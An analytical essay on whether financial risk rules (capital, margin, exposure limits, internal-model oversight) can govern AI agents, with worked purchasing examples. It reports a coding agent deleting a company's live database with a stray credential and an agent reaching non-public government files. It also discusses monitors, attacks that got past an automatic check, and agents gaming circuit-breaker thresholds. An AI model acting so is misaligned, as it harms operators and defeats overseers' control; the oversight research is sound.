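Many ordinary insurance policies are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, a standard form has let US insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze) reports that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate insurance. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents Cowbell's product as a way to fill the gaps.

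Other policies neither include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors from insurers and AI developers, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need special cover. But coverage is uncertain. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes disagreement over whether an autonomous AI system can count as an attacker under a cyber policy, and over who is liable for what it does.

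Some insurers link their cover to oversight. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC bases its approach on a standard with auditable safeguards. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Harbor would have good reason to monitor carefully because it would pay for whatever it missed.

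### Losses that are too uncertain or too large

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and for agents these barely exist. For example, the user reports collected in *Reward Hacking in the Wild* have no dollar amounts. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write that agent-caused losses are still not clearly assigned, priced or transferred. AI also changes quickly enough to make old records misleading, which is one reason *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes shared incident data and continuous monitoring. Until insurers have better data, their limits may be guesses too, although insurers will at least lose money if they set the limits too high.

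Better data would not help when the harm exceeds what the liable company and its insurer can pay. Suppose the purchasing company is worth $2 million and has $450,000 of insurance. It goes bankrupt whether its agents cause $3 million of damage or $50 million, so liability gives its owners no extra reason to prevent the larger loss. In the $50 million case, most of the victims' losses also go unpaid.

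The insurance industry has the same problem on a larger scale. In one scenario in the AIUC report, a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Yet the report expects insurers to be able to offer policies with limits in the billions only by 2030, and only if the industry coordinates. For the worst catastrophes, it suggests catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. If taxpayers provide the backstop, a government still has to decide how much risk agents may create.

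## The case that the financial comparison misleads

Applying fixed ceilings, minimum ratios, risk-based limits or liability to AI agents assumes that the agents resemble traders or banks closely enough for financial rules to work on them. At least seven differences might make this assumption wrong. Mehta, who based a proposal for AI laboratories on bank capital rules, concedes four of them.

### Oversight does not absorb losses

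Capital absorbs losses after they happen. A bank with $96,000 of capital can lose $50,000 and still repay its depositors in full. Oversight makes losses less likely, but reviewers have no fund to cover a bad purchase that gets past them.

The same percentage therefore means different things for a bank and for the company with 200 purchasing agents. A bank with a leverage ratio of 9.6% can cover all its losses until they reach 9.6% of its exposure. The company's ratio is also 9.6%, but reviewers who choose purchases at random prevent only 9.6% of its losses.

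| Bad purchases, out of $1 million | Loss that $96,000 of capital would cover | Loss that the reviewers would prevent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $960 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $4,800 |
| $200,000 | $96,000 | $19,200 |
| $1 million | $96,000 | $96,000 |

The two amounts match only if every purchase is bad. At lower error rates, a company that thought of its oversight as capital could overestimate its protection about tenfold.

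Bank supervisors distinguish capital from controls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory review process* warns that capital is no substitute for fixing fundamentally inadequate controls. Treating controls as a substitute for capital would also be a mistake.

Reviewers can do one thing that capital can't, which is to stop the agents. Suppose a faulty update makes every purchase bad, and the agents spread their 2,000 purchases evenly over the reviewers' six-hour day. In the first six minutes, each of the four reviewers checks one purchase. If each has an independent 80% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all four miss it is

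0.2⁴ = 0.16%.

By then the agents have spent about $17,000 rather than $1 million. So oversight may work very well against a fault that affects everything, if reviewers can shut down all the agents. It helps much less with rare, unrelated errors, because catching each one saves only $500.

### Agents are harder to measure and quicker to change

An auditor can check a bank's capital because the bank's assets must equal its debts plus the owners' stake. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such equation. The capability of a group of agents also isn't the sum of each agent's capability. If one agent can pay only approved suppliers and another can edit suppliers' bank details, each looks fairly safe on its own, but together they can send money to anyone.

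*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), gives a harmless example of the same effect. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, so together they can produce a financial report that none could produce alone.

Investors also trade banks' shares and bonds every day. Some evidence suggests that market prices signalled trouble at the British bank Northern Rock before it announced emergency funding in 2007. Nobody trades the risk of a company's AI purchasing agents. If an update made the agents careless, no market price would fall in response, and an insurer might not notice until the policy came up for renewal.

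Market prices are not a very reliable measure of risk, though. *The Turner Review*, the UK financial regulator's 2009 report on the banking crisis, found that rising asset prices had inflated banks' reported profits, and that much of their trading profit later proved illusory.

AI also changes faster than financial regulators usually work. Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with several years for bank credit. After a court struck down US position limits in 2012, the CFTC took until 2021 to finish a replacement. The purchasing company could switch models several times in a year, and each new model might make mistakes that its reviewers had never seen.

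Another difference is that AI agents can be copied. A bank or trader at its limit needs more capital or collateral before it can grow, but an operator can double its number of agents for little more than the cost of running them.

### Damage that a budget does not limit

An agent can do more harm with one credential than with a large budget. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was supposed to work in a test environment, but on the user's computer it found an access token that gave full access to PocketOS's account with its cloud provider, Railway.

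Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single request and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data.

A spending cap would have made no difference, because deleting the database cost nothing. An exposure limit would have been hard to apply, because the operator would have had to count a token that the agent came across by itself.

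Railway responded by applying a 48-hour delay to deletions requested directly by software, which had previously taken effect at once. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway also offered tokens that give access to only one project, but users creating a token couldn't easily tell which kind to choose. The company plans to make the difference clearer.

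PocketOS could get its data back because Railway had kept copies, but other kinds of damage, such as a leak of secret information, have no equivalent remedy. By contrast, a central bank can rescue a bank that is short of money by lending to it. *The Turner Review* notes that almost no bank could repay all its creditors at once without a central bank acting as lender of last resort.

In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to the government's account reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). This may not have been a hack, since Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Whether or not it was a hack, the agent's access to the files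 cannot be reversed.

### Function without form

Mehta also considers the harsher criticism that ratios and tiers could look rigorous and give people "false assurance" without the conditions that make them useful in banking. On this view, the proposed metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may move too fast for supervisors to exercise judgement, and the US agency that would run the scheme has little interest in enforcement.

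Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of bank rules, not their form. It would measure risk over weeks or quarters instead of years, and a dangerous test result could tighten controls immediately. The metrics would be provisional, and pilot exercises would calibrate them or show that they don't work. In one exercise, observers would time how long people took to assess and contain a simulated theft from a laboratory's internal agent.

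This answers the complaint about speed well. It is less convincing about the size of the limits, because an exercise can show how quickly people respond but not whether 1,000 weighted hours of testing is enough.

The reply is weakest on capital. Capital makes risk expensive, so banks take less of it, and it pays for the losses that still occur. Mehta's buffers consist of testing and tighter controls, which can make risk expensive but can't pay for losses, so a laboratory that met every requirement would still have nothing set aside for victims.

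### Restricting the environment

Tomašev and colleagues would rely less on a budget for each agent and more on the design of the place where agents interact. They worry that limited agents could together become able to do anything a person can, without anyone noticing. Several of their proposals still come from stock exchanges.

They would start with an insulated market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check payments and other outputs before they took effect. The purchasing agents could negotiate freely with suppliers' agents inside the market, but money could leave only through a single gateway.

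Complete isolation would make the market nearly useless, since its value comes from affecting the real world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a permeable market, in which designers define and monitor every channel to the outside. They admit that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people overseeing these channels.

Inside the market, each agent would register a role that determined which tools and data it could use. Barriers would also separate kinds of work, so an agent that runs code could not directly call one that retrieves data. A similar barrier would help stop the two agents from jointly redirecting supplier payments.

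Circuit breakers, named after the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges, would respond to sudden changes, which might include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The system might first charge particular agents more per transaction or slow them down, and in the worst case it would pause everything non-essential. Full activity would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

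For the purchasing company, a breaker might slow the agents at 3,000 purchases a day and stop them at 5,000. It would catch a runaway loop but not 2,000 ordinary-looking orders to a fraudulent supplier. Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, so the researchers would keep the triggers secret and change them. Secret, changing triggers make sense against a scheming agent, but they would frustrate an honest operator that wanted to know how many orders it could place.

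Outside the market, the law would hold a group of agents responsible much as it holds a company responsible for its employees' work. Insurers could refuse entry to agents that lack adequate controls, and overseers would inspect any group that accumulated too much power or computing capacity. This requires some central authority, which powerful people or the agents themselves might capture. The paper proposes this system without testing it and says many parts still need development.

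### Watching agents while they work

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) think regulators depend too much on reviewing events afterwards. They note that financial tools against system-wide risk focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge when agents interact. They want reviewers to see logs and test results while an AI system runs, and to have clear routes for escalation and possibly the authority to suspend it. They also want technical restrictions on what an agent can do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough.

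The Medicare case shows why live access might help. The incident happened in June, the public learned of it in September, and Martin reports that neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. A supervisor who could read the logs live might have stopped the agent or established that it was only following the website's directions.

Reed and colleagues accept that supervision on this scale would need automation, and that agents may learn to get around monitoring. They also point out that firms have a reason not to monitor carefully, because the evidence it produces can be used against them by a regulator, while a firm that barely looks can plausibly say it didn't know. A duty to keep and share logs would therefore work better than encouraging firms to do so.

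### Restricting what cannot be undone

Another option is to restrict agents' actions according to how hard they are to reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that would be harder to repair. For example, a company could let agents order returnable paper but require approval before they transfer money to a new bank account.

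Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. They count an action as exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

A backup can satisfy the first condition, but it cannot undo a disclosure. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 are in the least reversible class. Restoring a backup can also erase work that a colleague has added since it was made.

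Waghmare and Sufi tested an approval rule based on these classes on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The rule also required approval before an agent that had read data could send anything to an unapproved destination. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes flagged 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

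The improvement came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, the new rule also caught 18. The result therefore supports controlling outgoing information more than it supports the five classes.

The classes also depend on judgement, much as risk weights do. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi present reversibility as an addition to other limits.

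*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, combines reversibility with limits on reach. It saves a file's old contents before an agent changes the file, so it can treat editing as fairly safe. It also treats fetching web pages and publishing code as fairly safe, even though nobody can undo them, because the agent's tokens restrict it to named sites. Such a restriction would have been useful at PocketOS, where the token gave access to everything.

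### Where quantity limits still work

A limit on payments still makes sense despite the seven differences. Spending can be totaled in dollars across agents, so a ceiling on everything one operator's agents spend covers copies as well as originals. The lack of a lender of last resort strengthens the case for limits, since they have to prevent damage that nobody can repair later.

Limits on amounts don't suit credentials and private data. No spending cap would have saved PocketOS's database, and a rule that let an agent leak ten medical records a day would be absurd. For these, the operator has to decide which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there without approval.

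The lack of market prices and the speed of change are mainly a problem for limits modelled on margin, which need fresh estimates of risk, and less so for a fixed ceiling. A minimum ratio of oversight can still help stop agents from multiplying faster than reviewers, but meeting a 20% minimum does not cover the first 20% of a company's losses.

Restricting the kind of access an agent has also requires numerical limits. If the company could not reverse any of its 2,000 daily purchases and wanted a person to approve each one, its four reviewers could handle only 240 a day. It would have to limit irreversible purchases to that number, worth $120,000, and send the rest of its orders to suppliers that accept returns.

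## Can oversight capacity be measured and verified?

Under a 20% minimum ratio, the company with 200 purchasing agents could run only 96 of them. That figure rests on a single test, in which its four reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors. Each reviewer's true catch rate affects the limit directly:

240 reviews × catch rate × $500 ÷ 20% ÷ $5,000 = 120 agents × catch rate.

A score of 40 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 67% to 89% (95% confidence interval, Wilson method), so the rule could allow anywhere from 80 to 106 agents.

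| Planted errors | Caught | 95% range for the catch rate | Agents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 80 to 106 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 88 to 101 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 92 to 98 |

The company could run a larger test by planting ten errors a day for 20 working days, which would take up only about 4% of its reviews. A regulator could encourage larger tests by counting only the bottom of the range, so that a company with 50 test results could run 80 agents and one with 200 could run 88.

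More tests reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the planted errors are unlike real ones or if reviewers do better in tests than in routine work.

### Disagreement and fatigue

Many real decisions lack the known right answer that a planted error has. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model then rated them in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a reviewer strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

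Human reviewers might agree with each other more than these simulated ones, or less. But the same problem arises in purchasing. Anyone would call a wrong price on an invoice an error, while people can reasonably disagree about whether the office needed a $500 chair. A company that measures how often its reviewers catch wrong prices learns little about how well they judge whether a purchase was needed.

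Turan also modelled what happens when reviewers get tired. If a reviewer has already handled ℓ actions and can handle C before tiring, the chance of a correct decision is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Software decides which of the 125 actions to send to the reviewer and allows the rest. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th action, is right 80% of the time by the 35th, and is right 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

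| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions can get through either because the software escalates too little and allows them itself, or because it escalates so much that a tired reviewer approves them. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than observing it, and the finding that full escalation is worse follows from that assumption, so the percentages shouldn't be used to set a limit.

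But the formula shows that the company's test has a weakness, because the result could depend on when in the day the company planted the errors. Each reviewer checks 60 purchases a day. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer would catch about 79% of errors over the whole day, almost exactly what the company measured, but the rate would fall to 30% by the last purchase. If the company had planted all its errors before lunch, it could have measured a catch rate of 100%.

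### What reviewers do in practice

In the best observed evidence on planted errors, the detection rate is much lower than 80%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an AI agent's commands during a coding session. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

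Testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports the direction of Turan's assumption, although Turan's reviewers start out perfect and these testers started at 17%. Some of the decline might be a selection effect, since people who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

The company's reviewers would probably do better than the testers, because they spend six minutes on each purchase, while the testers were looking at short prompts in a project that wasn't theirs. If the reviewers did as badly, the 20% rule would allow 16 agents instead of 96. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was promoting an automatic check as the alternative. Still, a regulator could not safely assume that a person who clicks "approve" has checked anything.

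Ordinary usage data alone can't show how much oversight people are able to provide. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they aren't reading the prompts or that 97% of the commands are fine. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do pay attention to some requests. A company might get more from its reviewers by asking them to check a week's purchasing plan than by showing them every order.

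The higher interruption rate among experienced users is similarly ambiguous, since it may reflect better supervision or just more ambitious tasks. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy also found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, but these figures don't measure how many mistakes people caught.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed as output grew among 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had roughly twice the load.

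| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures show that a simple count of reviews could badly mislead. The number of pull requests that a person reviewed rose about 2.4 times, so a rule that counted approvals would have credited the company with far more oversight. But the number that received a written comment rose only about 1.7 times, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Nearly all the extra reviews per reviewer were approvals without comment.

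But He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. Perhaps the automated reviews caught what people no longer looked for, or the silent approvals were careful. Reversals also miss many faults, including those nobody has discovered yet. Without planted errors, the company can't tell whether its oversight weakened or just became more efficient.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes made without detectable AI help, but the rate fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. These people's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents were in use, so part of the gap comes from differences between the people rather than from the agents.

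### Breast cancer screening

Medical researchers have convincingly measured an increase in oversight capacity. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

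Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

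The same amount of reading could cover about 1.8 times as many scans, and each scan was about 1.09 times as likely to reveal a cancer that was present. In terms of the oversight ratio, verified capacity per reading therefore almost doubled.

The researchers could calculate the catch rate because they waited. They followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that doctors found between screenings. With AI support, screening detected about 340 cancers and another 82 came to light later, so the catch rate was roughly

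340 ÷ (340 + 82) = 81%.

No one had to plant test cases, so the radiologists could not improve the result by recognising them. Even with so many women, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group ran from 76.4% to 84.2%. Cancers found later fell from 93 to 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A purchasing company could copy part of this method, because it would find out about some bad purchases when goods never arrive or an accountant spots a double payment. If 1% of purchases were bad, reviewers would see about 144 bad ones in 60 working days, and the company could later count how many they had approved.

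Oversight of AI agents is harder to measure than the radiologists' task for two reasons. A fraudulent supplier can learn which invoices get through, whereas tumours don't adapt to the screening programme. The radiologists' trial also took more than four years from the first woman's enrolment to the end of follow-up. If an operator changes its AI model every few months, a trial that long would give it a precise catch rate only for agents it no longer used.

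### Whether AI reviewers can count

The automatic check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a separate trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found. If a measure of oversight capacity counts a tired person who catches 14% of errors, it should also count software that catches 89%.

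But if AI reviewers received full credit, the 20% minimum would no longer limit anything. Suppose a program checks every purchase and catches 30% of errors. The company's ratio would then be at least 30% whether it had 200 agents or 20,000. A regulator that counted AI reviewers would need a much higher minimum for people and software combined, and a separate minimum for people alone.

The capacity of people and software also can't simply be added together. Anthropic's testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so those commands were harder for people to catch too. The useful figure is how many errors each reviewer catches that the others miss.

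The 89% might not carry over to real work either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The software missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic does not consider the software a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

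False alarms also take up reviewers' time. The complete check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would mean about eight false alarms a day from the company's 2,000 daily purchases. The fast first stage, used alone, missed fewer real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. That would mean about 170 false alarms a day, which would take up most of the reviewers' time.

AI reviews of code also create work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of dealing with AI-driven code volume.

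A record without incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes that banks and other regulated companies relax their oversight of a type of coding task after at least 20 clean deployments in a row. But if 14% of deployments were faulty, there would still be a 5% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. Kang also requires, among other conditions, approval from compliance staff and a rejection rate below 5%. A low rejection rate could also come from reviewers who had stopped looking. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, so they would meet the rejection-rate condition.

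Kang's rule that an agent may not approve the deployment of its own code is a better safeguard, although a second copy of the same model could share the first one's mistakes. Before an AI reviewer counted towards a limit, the company should have to show that:

- it catches errors planted by outsiders, including ones disguised as a fraudster would disguise them
- it catches errors that the human reviewers miss
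- its results hold up after every change to the agents or to the reviewer itself
- people who check a random sample of its approvals find few mistakes

There is already some evidence on how well checks catch disguised errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it more credible. A persistent fraudster could still succeed by finding the remaining gaps.

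### Who does the measuring

A company that tests its own reviewers benefits when they score well. Banks have had a similar conflict of interest since regulators let them calculate capital requirements from their own risk estimates, and the results have been discouraging.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German banks' estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. From 2007, large banks could use their own estimates to calculate how much capital they needed, but they moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. This allowed an unusually clean comparison, because two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital, which reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5% for a typical borrower.

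Borrowers did not default less on those loans. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed 76% more capital for the loans. The banks also charged higher interest on them, so they seem to have known about the risk. The banks with the most to gain from understating the risk understated it the most.

American evidence points the same way. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks' estimates of default risk on loans they shared. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%. Slides for the paper put the maximum effect at 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

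Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time to test whether weak banks are just more optimistic. The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained.

The third study compares banks' trading losses with the risk they report. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, or about 0.6 days a quarter. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), losses exceeded the reported figure on an average of 0.08 days a quarter in 2002–06 and 1.64 in 2007–09. The financial crisis alone could explain that rise, but Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng also found, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure substantially more often in the next quarter. In their 2014 draft, a fall in capital of one standard deviation tripled the number of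 days on which this happened.

All three studies suggest that self-measurement is least reliable close to a limit. A company with 95 agents and a limit of 96 would have the strongest reason to conclude that its reviewers had improved and could oversee more agents.

A firm could inflate its measured catch rate without lying. It could plant obvious errors, hold the test in the morning, or warn reviewers that a test was coming. It could also repeat the test and report the best result. If the true catch rate were 80%, the best of five 50-error tests would average about 86%, enough for 103 agents instead of 96. German banks also seem to have understated risk in subtle ways. Behn and colleagues found that banks did not lower their risk estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. The underestimation was worst for loans made afterwards.

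The Basel Committee responded with an output floor, which stops a bank's reported figure from falling below 72.5% of the standard calculation. This limits large understatements but not smaller ones. If a bank's true figure equalled the standard one and it understated by 17.5%, it would report 82.5% of the standard figure, and the floor would have no effect. If a bank needed 76% more capital than it held, based on actual defaults, it would have only 57% of what it needed. Even if the standard calculation were exactly right, the floor would make up only a little over a third of that shortfall.

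For oversight, the equivalent would be a cap on the credit a company can claim, because companies gain by reporting a high catch rate. Suppose a regulator took 50% as the standard rate for purchasing reviews. A company could then claim at most

50% ÷ 72.5% = 69%,

which would allow 82 agents. But a bank's standard calculation draws on decades of loan losses, and there is no such record for reviewers of AI agents. The 50% is invented, and the published experiment that comes closest found 13.6%. Until there are better figures, independent testing seems more useful than a floor.

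### What would settle the question

A trial across perhaps 20 companies could answer most of this. Outside testers would plant errors at random times of day, without telling managers or reviewers, and vary the type of error and the number of purchases each reviewer had to check. This would replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one. The companies would also test their own reviewers and submit the scores before seeing the outsiders' results. The two sets of scores could then be compared, much as Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates for the same loan.

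The testers would then wait several months and count the real errors that the reviewers had approved. If reviewers who caught more planted errors also approved fewer real ones, and this link held when the AI model changed, regulators could reasonably base a limit on the tests. If the link disappeared with every new model, there would be little evidence to support a ratio of oversight to exposure, and fixed ceilings would be safer. A large gap between the companies' own scores and the outsiders' would be easier to deal with, since regulators could refuse to accept self-reported scores.

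## Do risk-based limits tighten at the worst moment?

Even if a company could measure its reviewers' capacity perfectly, a limit based on that capacity might fall at a bad time. Reviews take longest during an incident, when every purchase looks suspicious, so the company would have to switch off agents just when its staff were busiest. This is an example of **procyclicality**, the tendency of a rule to demand more in bad times and less in good times, which amplifies both. Limits modelled on margin are the most exposed to this problem, a minimum ratio of oversight to exposure is less exposed, and a fixed ceiling avoids it.

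### How a margin spiral works

The standard account comes from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. The wheat trader from the earlier margin example has $30,000 of collateral and holds 20 contracts at an initial margin of $1,500 each.

1. Wheat falls by ten cents a bushel. The trader loses $500 on each contract, or $10,000, and has $20,000 left. That is enough for 13 contracts.
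2. Because prices have become more volatile, the clearing house raises margin to $2,000. The trader can now hold only ten contracts and has to sell ten.
3. Other traders have to sell too, and their sales push wheat down by another five cents. The trader loses $250 on each remaining contract and has $17,500 left.
4. Margin rises to $2,500, so the trader can hold seven contracts and has to sell three more.

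These numbers are invented, but margin on a futures contract did rise from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish a loss spiral, in which falling prices use up traders' money, from a margin spiral, in which each contract requires more of it. The two spirals make each other worse. If traders are already close to their limits, a small loss can make buyers disappear suddenly.

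Margin requirements do not always tighten at the worst moment. If the people who set them know that a price has dropped only because buyers are temporarily scarce, they can expect a recovery and ask for less margin. Margin becomes destabilising when they can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news. People who set limits on AI agents will often have the same difficulty, since a burst of purchases flagged as suspicious could be due to a faulty model or an oversensitive alarm.

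### Accurate models can react very differently

Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2014), in *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models*, used five models to calculate margin for the same investment in US shares, with prices from 2009 to 2012. All five passed a standard back-test, but the ratio of the highest margin to the lowest ranged from 1.7 under the steadiest model to 6.2 under the most reactive. Across the models, the largest increase within 30 days ranged from 1% to 4% of the investment's value.

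A single setting can have a large effect on peak margin. When Murphy and colleagues changed how quickly one model reduced the weight of old prices, the peak margin on a $100 investment went from $2.80 to $6.40. A regulator that checked only whether a model covered past losses would miss this difference.

The purchasing company would face a similar choice about how to measure review time. Suppose reviews take six minutes each for 19 days and twelve minutes on the twentieth. A limit based on the twentieth day alone would halve, from 96 agents to 48. A limit based on the 20-day average of 6.3 minutes would fall only to 91, nearly twice as many agents as the reviewers could check that day.

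### March 2020 and the UK pension funds

*Review of margining practices* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2022), a joint report by the Basel Committee and international bodies for payments and securities regulation, found that clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion in March 2020, when Covid-19 disrupted markets. Daily variation margin peaked at $140 billion, up from about $25 billion. Initial margin rose by a similar proportion on portfolios that the clearing houses held constant for comparison, so most of the increase came from volatility and the models' reaction to it, not from traders taking larger positions.

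The result was costly, but traders mostly avoided fire sales, partly because central banks intervened. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash. Initial margin stayed roughly flat on derivatives that don't go through a clearing house, because the standard model for them is conservative and reacts little to volatility. Margin therefore doesn't have to jump in a crisis, although keeping it stable probably means traders post more in calm periods.

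The UK came closer to a spiral in September 2022. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed money to buy gilts, which are UK government bonds. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives a simplified example. A pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into such a fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund's holding is worth £120, the same as its debt, so the £30 is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may have to approve a transfer, and the fund can't wait for the money, so it sells gilts.

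After the government announced large tax and spending plans on 23 September, gilt prices fell sharply and the funds began selling. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that market contacts had warned of at least £50 billion in further sales. Normal trading in the affected gilts was about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank said it would buy gilts, and the interest rate on 30-year gilts fell by more than one percentage point that day. The Bank was prepared to buy £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in its first six auctions. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* describes how the purchases gave the funds time to raise money.

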